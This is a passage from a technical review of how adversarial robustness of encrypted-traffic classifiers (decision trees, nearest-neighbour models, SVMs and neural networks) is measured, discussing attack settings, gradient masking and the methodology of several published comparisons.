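| FGSM | Budget ε, one step | Accuracy at that ε | No error within the budget, or a curved boundary that one step missed |
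| PGD | Budget ε, number and size of steps | Accuracy at that ε | No error within the budget, or too little search |
| DeepFool | None in its basic form | Length of the perturbation | The attack did not converge, or the original answer was wrong |
| Carlini-Wagner | Values of c tried, number of steps | Success rate and length of the perturbation | The search failed |
| ZOO | Queries, step size, values of c tried | Success rate and length at a stated number of queries | The search failed, or it ran out of queries |

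Accuracy under PGD counts as robust accuracy because every altered flow lies within the same distance of its original. It means little if the budget is large enough to erase the differences between classes. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixels from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the right label. Similarly, a large enough budget lets an attacker give a chat flow and a streaming flow identical features. If a classifier still seems accurate at such a budget, the attack used to test it is broken.

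DeepFool perturbs each flow until its label changes, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Once it has converged on every correctly classified flow, accuracy is zero for fragile and robust classifiers alike. The distance it moves each flow is more informative. If three flows lie at L2 distances of 0.05, 0.27 and 0.9 from the boundary, two of them withstand a budget of 0.1 and one withstands a budget of 0.5. Publishing these distances therefore lets readers estimate robust accuracy for every L2 budget, something they can't do from the accuracy after DeepFool alone.

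Accuracy after DeepFool can be higher for the worse classifier. The attack changes whatever label the classifier gave, including a wrong one, so in a two-class task a successful attack on a misclassified flow makes its label correct. If DeepFool converges on every flow, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 10%, while one with 70% accuracy falls only to 30% and appears more robust. With more classes the effect is weaker but remains, because the nearest other class may be the right one. Researchers can avoid it by attacking only flows that the classifier labels correctly.

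A high score after ZOO is the most ambiguous result, because it may reflect a distant boundary, too few queries, steps of the wrong size or a flat output that gives no gradient. Researchers can separate these explanations by plotting the attack's success rate against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the attack stops, the score depends more on the stopping point than on the classifier. With full access to a neural network, they can also run PGD or Carlini-Wagner on the same flows. If the white-box attack finds errors at distances that ZOO could have reached, ZOO's search failed to find them.

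These differences affect how well the results of Maarouf and colleagues can show which classifiers are more robust. They generated all their attacks with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and described them all as white-box, although ZOO uses only the classifier's outputs. They report the batch size, learning rate and number of training epochs for the neural networks, but no ε, step size or query limit for the attacks. Judging by the classifiers' scores after the attacks, they found DeepFool the most effective of the three on both datasets. For neural networks, the method nearly guarantees this result, because DeepFool can make its perturbations as large as it needs to, while PGD has to stay within its budget. The low scores show that DeepFool reached the networks' decision boundaries, but without the lengths of the perturbations, they don't show whether those boundaries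 were close to the original inputs.

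## What theory says about trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks

PGD and DeepFool follow a classifier's gradient, and ZOO follows an estimate of it. This approach suits neural networks, whose scores usually change gradually with the input. A decision tree's scores do not change until a feature crosses a threshold, so all three attacks can fail on a tree even when a tiny change to the input would change its prediction. Other attacks suit trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers better, and some of them find the smallest change that alters the prediction. In tests of these attacks on images of handwritten digits, some classical classifiers were less robust than neural networks and others were more robust.

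### Why trees and vote counts have no useful gradient

For example, a tree might have a single split on x₁, the standardised mean forward inter-arrival time. It classifies a flow as "streaming" if x₁ is below 0.30 and as "chat" otherwise. In the "chat" leaf, 90% of the training flows were chat, so the tree assigns every flow in that leaf a 0.9 probability of chat. In the "streaming" leaf, this probability is 0.2.

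A chat flow with x₁ = 0.31 lies 0.01 from the threshold. The derivative of the probability is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. PGD multiplies its step by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so the flow does not move. DeepFool divides by the gradient's length, so its step is undefined.

ZOO compares the outputs at two points, one on each side of the input at a distance h. Whether it detects the split depends on h. (ZOO uses logarithms of the probabilities, but the plain probabilities show the same effect.)

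| h | Values of x₁ queried | Probability of "chat" | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3099 and 0.3101 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 and 0.33 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 17.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 and 0.51 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1.75 |

The tree looks perfectly robust when h = 0.0001, but when h = 0.2 the attacker can see that x₁ should go down, and lowering it by just over 0.01 changes the tree's prediction.

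A larger h is not always better. If the tree had a second split at 0.15 and predicted "chat" again below it, the queries at 0.11 and 0.51 would both return "chat", and ZOO would miss the streaming region between them.

A random forest averages many trees, so its score changes in many small steps and is constant between them. Suppose a forest has 1,000 thresholds on x₁, spaced evenly over four standard deviations. The thresholds are 0.004 apart, so two queries 0.0002 apart have only a 5% chance of having a threshold between them. Two queries 0.4 apart have about 100 thresholds between them, so the difference in their scores shows the general trend.

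A k-nearest-neighbour classifier normally scores each class by its share of the neighbours' votes. With k = 5, each score is a multiple of 0.2 and stays constant until the input moves far enough to change the vote count among its five nearest neighbours.

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 has stored only a chat flow at (0, 0) and a streaming flow at (1, 0). Its boundary is the line halfway between them, x₁ = 0.5. A new flow at (0.4, 0) gets a probability of 1 for "chat", and so do all the points ZOO queries around it with h = 0.0001. Raising x₁ by just over 0.1 changes the prediction to "streaming".

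### Which attacks the software can run on which classifiers

Maarouf and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library whose documentation lists the type of classifier that an attack can be used on. One version of its adversarial patch attack, for example, works only on neural networks. ART also supports classical models from libraries such as scikit-learn and XGBoost, but an attack can be run on a model only if the model provides what the attack requires.

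FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner need derivatives. Neural networks, logistic regression and SVMs with smooth kernels have useful ones, but decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and ordinary KNN do not. A paper that reports a decision tree's accuracy under PGD therefore has to explain where the gradient came from. It may have come from a neural network, in a transfer attack, or from a smooth approximation of the tree.

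ZOO needs only class scores, and ART can run it on a random forest. With h = 0.25 and a forest of ten trees trained on 200 MNIST digits, ZOO reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to 28.5%. It had no perturbation budget, so the 28.5% still classified correctly are images on which the search failed.

In that test, h was 2,500 times the 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues used on neural networks. Defaults also vary between libraries. In Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, another version of the attack, the default h is 0.2. Maarouf and colleagues do not report the h they used, so if a tree or KNN classifier keeps a high score under ZOO in their results, readers cannot tell whether the boundary was far away or h was too small.

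### Gradient masking

The tree in the example has no defence, yet gradient-based attacks fail on it. This is gradient masking, the effect that made defensive distillation look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the defences' developers had set.

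Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a classifier's gradient can fail. They call it shattered when it is missing or wrong because the classifier contains operations without a usable derivative. It can also be random because the classifier makes random choices on each run, or it can shrink to nothing or grow without limit over a very long computation. A decision tree's gradient is shattered.

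One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles a tree because it replaces each pixel value with the results of a series of threshold tests (above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on). A pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, a network with this encoding had 50% accuracy under an attack by the defence's developers with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to obtain its output, but replaced each hard threshold with a gradual ramp when they computed the gradient. This reduced accuracy to 0%. A second network combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training on altered inputs. Its accuracy fell from the claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone.

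A clue was already present in the developers' results. Inputs computed on a different network had reduced the second network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the white-box attack should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
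- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

A decision tree attacked with PGD can show the last four. A random starting point makes the result harder to interpret. In the example with ε = 0.1, PGD starts somewhere between 0.21 and 0.41 and stays there because the gradient is zero. It succeeds if that point is below 0.30, which happens 45% of the time. With ten restarts, the chance that every run fails drops to about 0.3%. PGD is then a random search, and the tree's accuracy under attack depends mainly on the number of restarts.

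A defence may show none of the five warning signs and still owe its apparent robustness to masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

### Advice on sound evaluation

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) draw on experience with failed defences to advise on testing new ones. They consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient, because the attacks' developers tuned those settings on other models. ZOO's developers chose h = 0.0001 for neural networks, and a decision tree differs from those networks much more than one neural network differs from another.

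For this reason, they recommend at least one attack that does not use gradients and one that uses only the final label. They also recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often, and reporting every setting.

They also explain that when several attacks are used, an input should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on flows 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on flows 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them can fool the classifier on seven flows, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%.

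A fair comparison between model families gives both classifiers the same attack budget and takes the worst result for each input over all attacks. The attacks may differ between classifiers, because the best attack on a tree is not the best attack on a neural network. Carlini and colleagues reject conclusions of the form "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y", especially when one attack is strong and the other weak. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) similarly tests malware detectors with seven attacks, including gradient descent, mixed-integer programming and evolutionary search.

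The advice comes with a warning that a useless defence could pass every item. Later work tailors attacks more closely to their targets. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences, each based on a study of the defence's paper and source code. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a defence whose developers had cited its interpretable gradients as part of the evidence for its robustness. It points out that a model can have such gradients and still be barely robust.

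### Attacks that suit each classifier

For a linear classifier, the distance formulas behind DeepFool and FGSM already give the smallest change exactly, in the L2 and L∞ norms respectively.

A single decision tree is almost as easy to attack. Each leaf covers a box in feature space, bounded by the thresholds on the path to it. The attacker measures the distance from the input to every box with a different label and picks the nearest. A tree with 200 leaves needs at most 200 such calculations.

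In a forest or a boosted ensemble, the attacker has to change several trees at once. Suppose three trees vote on a flow at (0.31, 0.50):

- Tree A answers "chat" unless x₁ is below 0.30.
- Tree B answers "chat" unless x₂ is above 0.55.
- Tree C answers "chat" unless x₁ is below 0.10.

All three trees vote "chat", so the attacker must change two votes. Changing A and B takes a shift of 0.01 in x₁ and 0.05 in x₂, an L2 distance of 0.051. Changing A and C takes a shift of 0.21 in x₁ alone. The first option is better for an attacker who wants a small change, and the second for one who can alter only a single feature. A model with hundreds of trees has far too many combinations to check one by one.

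Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote this search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold has a variable that is 1 if the feature lies below it and 0 if not. Other variables indicate which leaf each tree reaches. Constraints exclude contradictions, such as a value below 0.10 but not below 0.30, and require the ensemble's answer to change. Solving the program finds the point nearest the original input that satisfies all the constraints.

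If the solver finishes, no change smaller than the one it found exists. It may take very long, because Kantchelian and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, running times were acceptable for ordinary ensembles. The solver can also handle dependencies between features. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a group of binary features of which exactly one must be 1. For traffic, one could in principle require the minimum gap between packets to stay below the mean gap.

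The nearest-neighbour boundary consists of pieces of the halfway lines between stored examples of different classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, use the distance from an input z to one such line:

( ‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖² ) / ( 2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ ).

Here xᵢ is a stored example from the correct class and xⱼ is one from another class. For the flow at (0.4, 0), the formula gives (0.36 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.1.

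An attack that moves the input straight towards the nearest stored example of another class can move it further than necessary. A flow at (0.4, 2) is 0.1 from the line x₁ = 0.5, but it has to travel 0.35 to reach that line on the straight path to the streaming flow at (1, 0).

More stored examples add more lines to cross. If the classifier also stores a chat flow at (1, 3), the flow at (0.4, 2) must end up closer to the streaming flow than to either chat flow. It must move 0.1 to the right and 0.5 down, a distance of 0.51. Wang and colleagues find this shortest route by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, for each stored example of another class. The distance to the farthest line, 0.5 here, is a quick lower bound. On MNIST, each test image had about 54,000 such programs, but sorting and bounds of this kind left an average of 2.53 to solve.

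For k above 1, the number of possible majorities grows too fast to compute the distance exactly, so Wang and colleagues calculate an upper bound from an attack and a lower bound from the geometry.

Decision-based attacks work on any classifier because they use only its final label. They start from an input that the classifier already labels differently and move towards the original. In the one-split tree, an attacker who has a streaming flow with x₁ = 0.10 can repeatedly halve the interval between 0.10 and 0.31. Ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.0002, although every gradient is zero. With many features, an attack must also search sideways along the boundary for a closer point. The Boundary Attack does this with random steps and keeps only those that preserve the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues report that its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box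 attacks, but that it needs many more queries.

| Classifier | Suitable attack | What the result gives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Distance formula | Exact smallest change |
| Single decision tree | Distance to every leaf with another label | Exact smallest change |
| Random forest, boosted trees | Mixed-integer program | Exact smallest change, if the solver finishes |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | Quadratic programs | Exact smallest change |
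| KNN with k above 1 | Quadratic programs for selected neighbours | Upper bound, with a separate lower bound |
| SVM with a smooth kernel | PGD or Carlini-Wagner | Upper bound |
| Neural network | PGD or Carlini-Wagner | Upper bound |
| Any classifier | Decision-based attack | Upper bound |

### How close the wrong answers lie

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Five, including boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network with three hidden layers and an SVM with a smooth (radial basis function) kernel, had error rates of 0.20% to 0.25%. The two linear models had error rates of 1.5%. The researchers then took 100 images that all seven classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would cause a misclassification.

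The boosted trees and the random forest were highly accurate, but fooling them took the smallest changes, whether measured by the number of altered pixels, the sum of the changes, the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. Fooling the SVM took the largest changes.

The distances for the trees are exact, but those for the neural network and the SVM come from gradient descent, so they are upper bounds. A better attack might have found smaller distances for the network, closer to those for the trees. But the comparison also included a model equivalent to a shallow neural network, for which the solver could find exact distances. This model was about as robust as the deeper network. It was also more robust than the trees, and imperfect attacks cannot explain that difference because both sets of distances are exact.

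Wang and colleagues found the opposite order with a different classical method, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. They compared it with a CNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) under an L∞ budget of 0.1.

| | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 98.9% | 18.3% |
| MNIST, 1-nearest-neighbour | 96.6% | 72.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 90.6% | 18.2% |
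| Fashion-MNIST, 1-nearest-neighbour | 76.5% | 21.8% |

The accuracy under attack is exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier but an upper limit for the CNN, so a stronger attack could only widen the gap. The nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage is large on MNIST but small on Fashion-MNIST, where it was much less accurate even before the attack. Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is the better model, and they expect it to do badly on complex images.

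The same work measured how much a poor attack can overstate the robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier. On 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the mean L2 distance to a misclassification was 1.49. Moving each image towards a nearby example of another class gave a mean of 1.85, and moving it towards the average of another class gave 4.56. Every attack succeeded on every image, so success rates would not have shown this difference. Gradient descent on a smoothed version of the classifier came much closer to the 1.49 figure, with a mean of 1.62.

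It is unclear from these measurements whether a larger k improves robustness. On a task with only 0s and 8s, the distance that the best attack found rose from 2.49 at k = 1 to 3.79 at k = 9, but the lower bound fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18. The distance may have risen only because the attack became less effective as k increased.

### Whether theory predicts an order

The distance between classes limits the robustness of every classifier. If two flows of different classes lie a distance d apart, a classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the two is within d/2 of a wrong answer. In ISCX, some Hangouts calls also produced flows labelled "browsing", so flows of different classes may have very similar statistics. If they do, no model can classify them all correctly with a wide margin.

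Where the classes are further apart, the training method influences where the boundary runs. With a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, a stored flow has to move at least half the distance to the closest stored flow of another class before it is misclassified. An SVM maximises its margin, but if the boundary is curved, it does so in the space defined by the kernel. A decision tree chooses splits that make the resulting groups purer, and it may use only one of several informative features.

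Suppose two classes sit at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A tree can separate them perfectly with one split, x₁ = 0.5, which an attacker can cross with an L2 change of just over 0.5. The nearest-neighbour boundary uses all three features, and crossing it takes an L2 change of about 0.87. In the L∞ norm, both boundaries are 0.5 away, so even in this simple case, which classifier is more robust depends on the norm.

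Relying on a few features also weakens other models. Kantchelian and colleagues found that a linear model was easier to fool when its training penalty favoured few non-zero weights than when the penalty spread the weights out.

Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that KNN's robustness can approach that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. The result does not guarantee this for a particular k and a few thousand flows. Finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is NP-hard for tree ensembles and common neural networks, but feasible for 1-nearest-neighbour. These findings do not rank the classifiers by robustness, because they describe how hard it is to compute the smallest change, not how large that change is.

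Theory therefore gives no general ranking of deep and classical classifiers by robustness. On digits, tree ensembles were less robust than neural networks, but 1-nearest-neighbour was more robust than a CNN. Training can also reverse a ranking. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD kept 89% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 73% at a budget of only 0.1. The ranking may differ again for flow statistics. Kantchelian and colleagues chose digits partly because pixels can vary independently, whereas the mean, minimum and maximum of the same packet gaps constrain one another.

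Theory does predict the direction of certain measurement errors. If researchers run only gradient-based attacks with small steps, trees and KNN will look more robust than they are. If they compare exact distances for trees with the results of a weak attack on a neural network, the comparison will unfairly favour the network.

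## Controlled experiments on flow statistics

Several research groups have trained different kinds of classifier on the same flow statistics and then attacked them by altering those statistics directly, so differences in input cannot explain differences in robustness. If the attacks also have the same limit on how much they can change the statistics, and each attack suits its target, such an experiment measures how much the statistics must change to alter a classifier's prediction. It does not test whether a sender could produce traffic with the altered statistics.

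Maarouf and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the robustness of deep and classical classifiers on encrypted traffic. The deep classifiers withstood ZOO and PGD attacks better on two complete datasets, but did worse when the researchers separated VPN traffic from ordinary traffic. Later experiments also disagree about which type is more robust, partly because some attacks fail on tree-based classifiers that other attacks fool easily.

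### Five classifiers on five timing features

Maarouf and colleagues reduced both of their datasets, ISCX and NIMS, to five features, which they selected by mutual information. The mutual information between a feature X and the class Y is the amount by which knowing the feature lowers the entropy of the class:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

For the split of chat and voice flows that lowered the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

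The researchers chose the same five time-based features for both datasets: the flow's duration, and the mean and maximum of the forward and backward inter-arrival times. NIMS also contains packet lengths and counts, but the researchers did not use them, so the results may not hold for classifiers that use packet sizes.

Maarouf and colleagues standardised the features, then trained C4.5, KNN, a multilayer perceptron, a CNN and an RNN on about 80% of the flows and tested them on the rest. They did this separately for NIMS, all of ISCX, the VPN part of ISCX and the non-VPN part.

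| Data | Classes | Training flows | Test flows | Average training flows per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX, complete | 14 | 15,005 | 3,752 | 1,072 |
| ISCX, non-VPN part | 7 | 7,172 | 1,793 | 1,025 |
| ISCX, VPN part | 7 | 7,835 | 1,958 | 1,119 |
| NIMS | 6 | 11,408 | 2,936 | 1,901 |

All three networks were small. The multilayer perceptron had two hidden layers of 180 and 160 neurons, or about 32,000 adjustable weights for 14 classes. The CNN and the RNN each had layers of 84 and 64 neurons. The researchers trained the networks for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64 flows, with a learning rate of 0.01. They used the scikit-learn library for the classical models. Its decision trees follow CART, a close relative of C4.5. They do not give the tree's depth or the value of k for KNN.

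Without an attack, the deep models had better average scores than the classical ones on both complete datasets. The comparison may have slightly favoured the deep models. Maarouf and colleagues tried several batch sizes and numbers of epochs to get the best accuracy, and they describe only one split of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. If they chose the settings using the same flows they later used for testing, the networks' scores are somewhat too high. They mention no comparable search over k or tree depth.

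### Results by dataset and attack

Maarouf and colleagues show the scores after each attack only as bar charts, and their text says which group did better on average.

| Data | ZOO | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX, complete | Deep more robust | Deep more robust | No comparison in words; deep models did worse than under the other two attacks |
| NIMS | Deep more robust | Deep more robust | Classical more robust |
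| ISCX, VPN and non-VPN parts | Classical more robust on average over the three attacks | Same average | Same average |

They conclude that deep models withstand the tested attacks better on average. The text supports this for four of the six combinations of dataset and attack on the two complete datasets. On the six combinations from the two parts of ISCX, the classical models did better on average. The overall conclusion therefore holds only if the complete datasets are given more weight or if the deep models won by wider margins than they lost, and the text doesn't report the margins.

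The deep models also started from higher scores, so they could have lost as much as the classical models and still finished ahead.

Averaging over each group also hides differences within it. The classical group has only two members, so if one collapses, the group's average falls by half that loss, even if the other is the most robust of all five classifiers. The researchers mention no repeated runs. A network retrained from different random weights can have different decision boundaries, so one run per model is not enough to tell how much of a lead is due to chance.

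### What the attacks may have measured

Maarouf and colleagues do not say how they applied PGD and DeepFool, which need gradients, to C4.5 and KNN. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security classifiers, lists gradient-based attacks as not applicable to XGBoost, a boosted-tree model.

The simplest workaround would have been a transfer attack, in which flows altered to fool one of the neural networks are also used against the classical models. This could explain the results on NIMS. PGD can push every feature to the edge of the budget, which may also carry a flow across a tree's thresholds. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the network's boundary, and the tree's boundary may lie elsewhere. The networks would then do badly under DeepFool because it targets their boundary, while the classical models would make fewer errors. But nothing in the paper confirms that the researchers used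 this workaround.

ZOO with small query steps tends to overstate the robustness of trees and KNN. The classical models still did worse than the networks under ZOO on both complete datasets, so this error cannot explain the networks' lead.

ZOO may also have failed on the neural networks. In the *CARE* experiments on CICIDS2017, a collection of recorded intrusions, ZOO fooled a multilayer perceptron on 2.32% of inputs, an SVM on 2.58% and XGBoost on 21.96%. Maarouf and colleagues found a similar ranking but published no budgets or perturbation sizes, so readers cannot tell whether ZOO searched badly on their networks.

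The missing budget also matters because the five features were standardised, and times between packets often include a few very large values that inflate the standard deviation. Suppose the mean gap has a standard deviation of 4 seconds because some flows are almost idle, while most flows have gaps of less than 0.1 seconds. A tree could put a threshold at 0.05 seconds. A flow with a mean gap of 0.03 seconds would then be 0.005 standard deviations from the threshold, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations could move it 20 times that distance.

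A neural network would need a very steep slope to separate 0.03 from 0.05 seconds on that scale. If training doesn't produce one, the network misses the distinction and loses accuracy, but its output is also less sensitive to small changes. This could explain part of the networks' lead under PGD and ZOO. Repeating the experiment with the logarithms of the times would be a simple test, because 0.03 and 0.05 are much further apart, relative to the spread of the data, on a logarithmic scale.

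### Why the order changed when ISCX was divided

Maarouf and colleagues attribute the classical models' better results on the two parts of ISCX to overfitting by the deep models. They argue that deep models need large datasets to avoid overfitting, and each part has about half as many flows as the whole. They do not report accuracy on the training flows, which would show whether the deep models had overfitted.

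Dividing the data hardly changed the number of training flows per class, which was 1,072 for the complete dataset, 1,025 for the non-VPN part and 1,119 for the VPN part. But the total fell by half while the networks presumably stayed the same size, so the multilayer perceptron had about four weights per training flow instead of two. That makes overfitting more likely, but classical models can overfit too. A decision tree grown without a limit and KNN with k = 1 can both fit their training flows almost perfectly.

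The networks may also have trained for too short a time. With batches of 64, 20 epochs give 4,700 weight updates for 15,005 flows and 2,260 for 7,172 flows. If the researchers kept the same settings, the networks trained on each part received about half as many updates, which could have left them underfitted.

Dividing ISCX also cut the number of classes from 14 to seven in each part. In the complete dataset, a classifier can mistake VPN chat for ordinary chat. This error is impossible in either part, so an attack has different decision boundaries to cross.

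The NIMS results help only a little in choosing between these explanations. NIMS has just six classes, yet the deep models kept their lead under ZOO and PGD, so having few classes is not enough to reverse the order. But NIMS also has more training flows than either part of ISCX, and its classes are SSH services instead of general traffic types. The deep models might need more than about 8,000 training flows to keep their lead, or the type of traffic might explain the difference.

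Two further tests would separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the number of classes. The researchers could train the models on half of the complete ISCX dataset, keeping all 14 classes, and on a random sample of about 7,500 flows from NIMS. If the classical models also outperformed the networks in these tests, the amount of data would be the likely cause of their advantage. Matching the number of weight updates would then show whether the networks had just needed more training.

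Standardisation may also have affected the comparison. If the researchers rescaled each part separately, the same numerical budget would allow different delays in the two parts. For example, a change of 0.1 standard deviations could represent two seconds in VPN traffic and four seconds in ordinary traffic.

### A support vector machine and a neural network

*The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* compares one classical and one deep classifier on ten classes of internet traffic, including web, mail, databases, games and peer-to-peer file sharing. The classical classifier was an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, and the deep one was a neural network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The researchers used 80% of the dataset's 377,526 flows for training. Without an attack, the SVM classified 89% of the test flows correctly and the neural network 98%.

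The researchers then tried to make mail traffic look like any other class. Their method has three steps:

1. Use mutual information to find the features that best distinguish the classes.
2. Calculate a small change that brings these features closer to their values in another class, measuring distance by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences).
3. Add the change to a mail flow and give the result to the classifier.

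The SVM's accuracy on mail fell from 85% to about 24%, and the neural network's fell from 96% to 11%. The SVM was more robust because it lost less accuracy and its final accuracy was higher.

The researchers describe the attack as white-box, but the method they explain uses statistics of the data rather than either classifier's gradient. This avoids testing either model with an attack designed for the other. However, an attack that used each model's internals might have found errors in both that this one missed, so the two final accuracies are only upper limits on accuracy under attack. The researchers do not report how large the changes to mail flows were.

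The accuracies before and after the attack also seem to cover different flows. The test set contained 5,700 mail flows, and the researchers altered 700 of them. Even if the models misclassified every altered flow, accuracy over all 5,700 could fall by only 12 percentage points. The final figures of 24% and 11% must therefore refer to the altered flows alone, while the initial figures appear to refer to the whole class. If the researchers picked flows that both models had classified correctly, the initial accuracy on those flows was 100%.

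Very little of the traffic in this test was encrypted. The dataset comes from work that Andrew Moore and Denis Zuev published in 2005, when most mail and web traffic was still unencrypted. Its clearest example of encrypted traffic is SSH, which shares the interactive class with unencrypted remote logins such as Telnet. Since the attack altered only mail, the result is evidence about classifiers of flow statistics in general but provides little evidence about encryption.

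The same work reports the opposite result for intrusion detection, where the network was more robust than the SVM. The researchers used NSL-KDD, a dataset derived from simulated traffic of the late 1990s, and tried to make denial-of-service attacks look normal by altering two of 118 features by less than 0.01. The SVM's accuracy on the attack class fell below 1%, while the network's fell by 70.7%. The SVM's advantage on mail therefore did not carry over to this experiment, even though the researchers and method were the same.

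*Black-box adversarial machine learning attack on network traffic classification* (Usama, Qayyum and colleagues, 2019) describes a related experiment on encrypted traffic, using the Tor-nonTor dataset. Tor hides who is communicating with whom by encrypting traffic in several layers and passing it through a series of relays. The attack again used mutual information to select features, but assumed no knowledge of the classifier or its training data. The last two rows of the table show the accuracies given in *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024).

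| Task | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ten traffic classes, mail flows altered | 85% to about 24% | 96% to 11% |
| Denial of service or normal | Below 1% after the attack | Fell by 70.7% |
| Tor or not Tor | 93.54% to 77.41% | 96% to 77% |
| Traffic types in the Tor dataset, chat flows altered | 96.4% to 63.95% | 96.3% to 2% |

After the attack, the two models were almost equally accurate at telling Tor from other traffic. For chat, the neural network lost nearly all its accuracy, while the SVM kept about two thirds. Both had started at the same accuracy on chat, so a difference in performance before the attack cannot explain the gap.

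The results for chat and mail agree with what Kantchelian and colleagues found on handwritten digits, where an SVM with the same type of kernel was the hardest of seven classifiers to fool. They also show why "classical" is too broad a category to rank. Maarouf and colleagues tested a tree and KNN but no SVM, so a finding that neural networks are more robust than those two models doesn't conflict with an SVM being more robust than a neural network.

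### Encrypted flows and the choice of attack on trees

Later experiments report budgets more often, but those on encrypted traffic do not always include both deep and classical classifiers. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a random forest and XGBoost that separated malicious from harmless flows in HIKARI-2021, a dataset of TLS-encrypted flows. They sampled 10,000 flows of each class and used 83 features, including timing, packet and byte statistics, and TLS handshake properties.

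The attacks could change every feature by up to 0.30 standard deviations. Rajhans and Khawarev measured accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.30 and averaged it as follows:

RI = (1 / ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε.

The result is called the robustness index. A classifier with 100% accuracy at every budget would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to zero would score 0.5.

The experiments used ZOO, HopSkipJump (a decision-based attack), and the Square Attack, which tries random changes to groups of features and keeps those that raise the classifier's loss.

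| | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Robustness index, ZOO | 0.654 | 0.997 |
| Robustness index, HopSkipJump | 0.619 | 0.894 |
| Robustness index, Square Attack | 0.492 | 0.438 |

The Square Attack brought XGBoost's average accuracy below 0.5, even though the average includes the unattacked score of 0.999. ZOO seemed almost unable to fool the same model. In five repetitions with different random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged 0.537 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so it was not an accident of one run.

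Most of ZOO's queries produced no change in XGBoost's output, so its steps were close to random. A shortage of queries does not explain its failure, since for 83 features it made 20 × 84 = 1,680 queries per flow at each budget, compared with 150 for the Square Attack.

Rajhans and Khawarev also raised ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 in a test on phishing web addresses, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. On a tree model, then, a success rate that does not rise with more queries may just mean that the attack is getting no useful information.

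The two tree models also rank differently under ZOO and the Square Attack. XGBoost leads by 0.343 under ZOO, while the random forest leads by 0.054 under the Square Attack. The Square Attack's figures deserve more weight because they are closer to the worst case, but a difference of 0.054 on 300 test flows is too small to establish that the forest is better. Both models were fragile when the attacker could change all 83 features freely.

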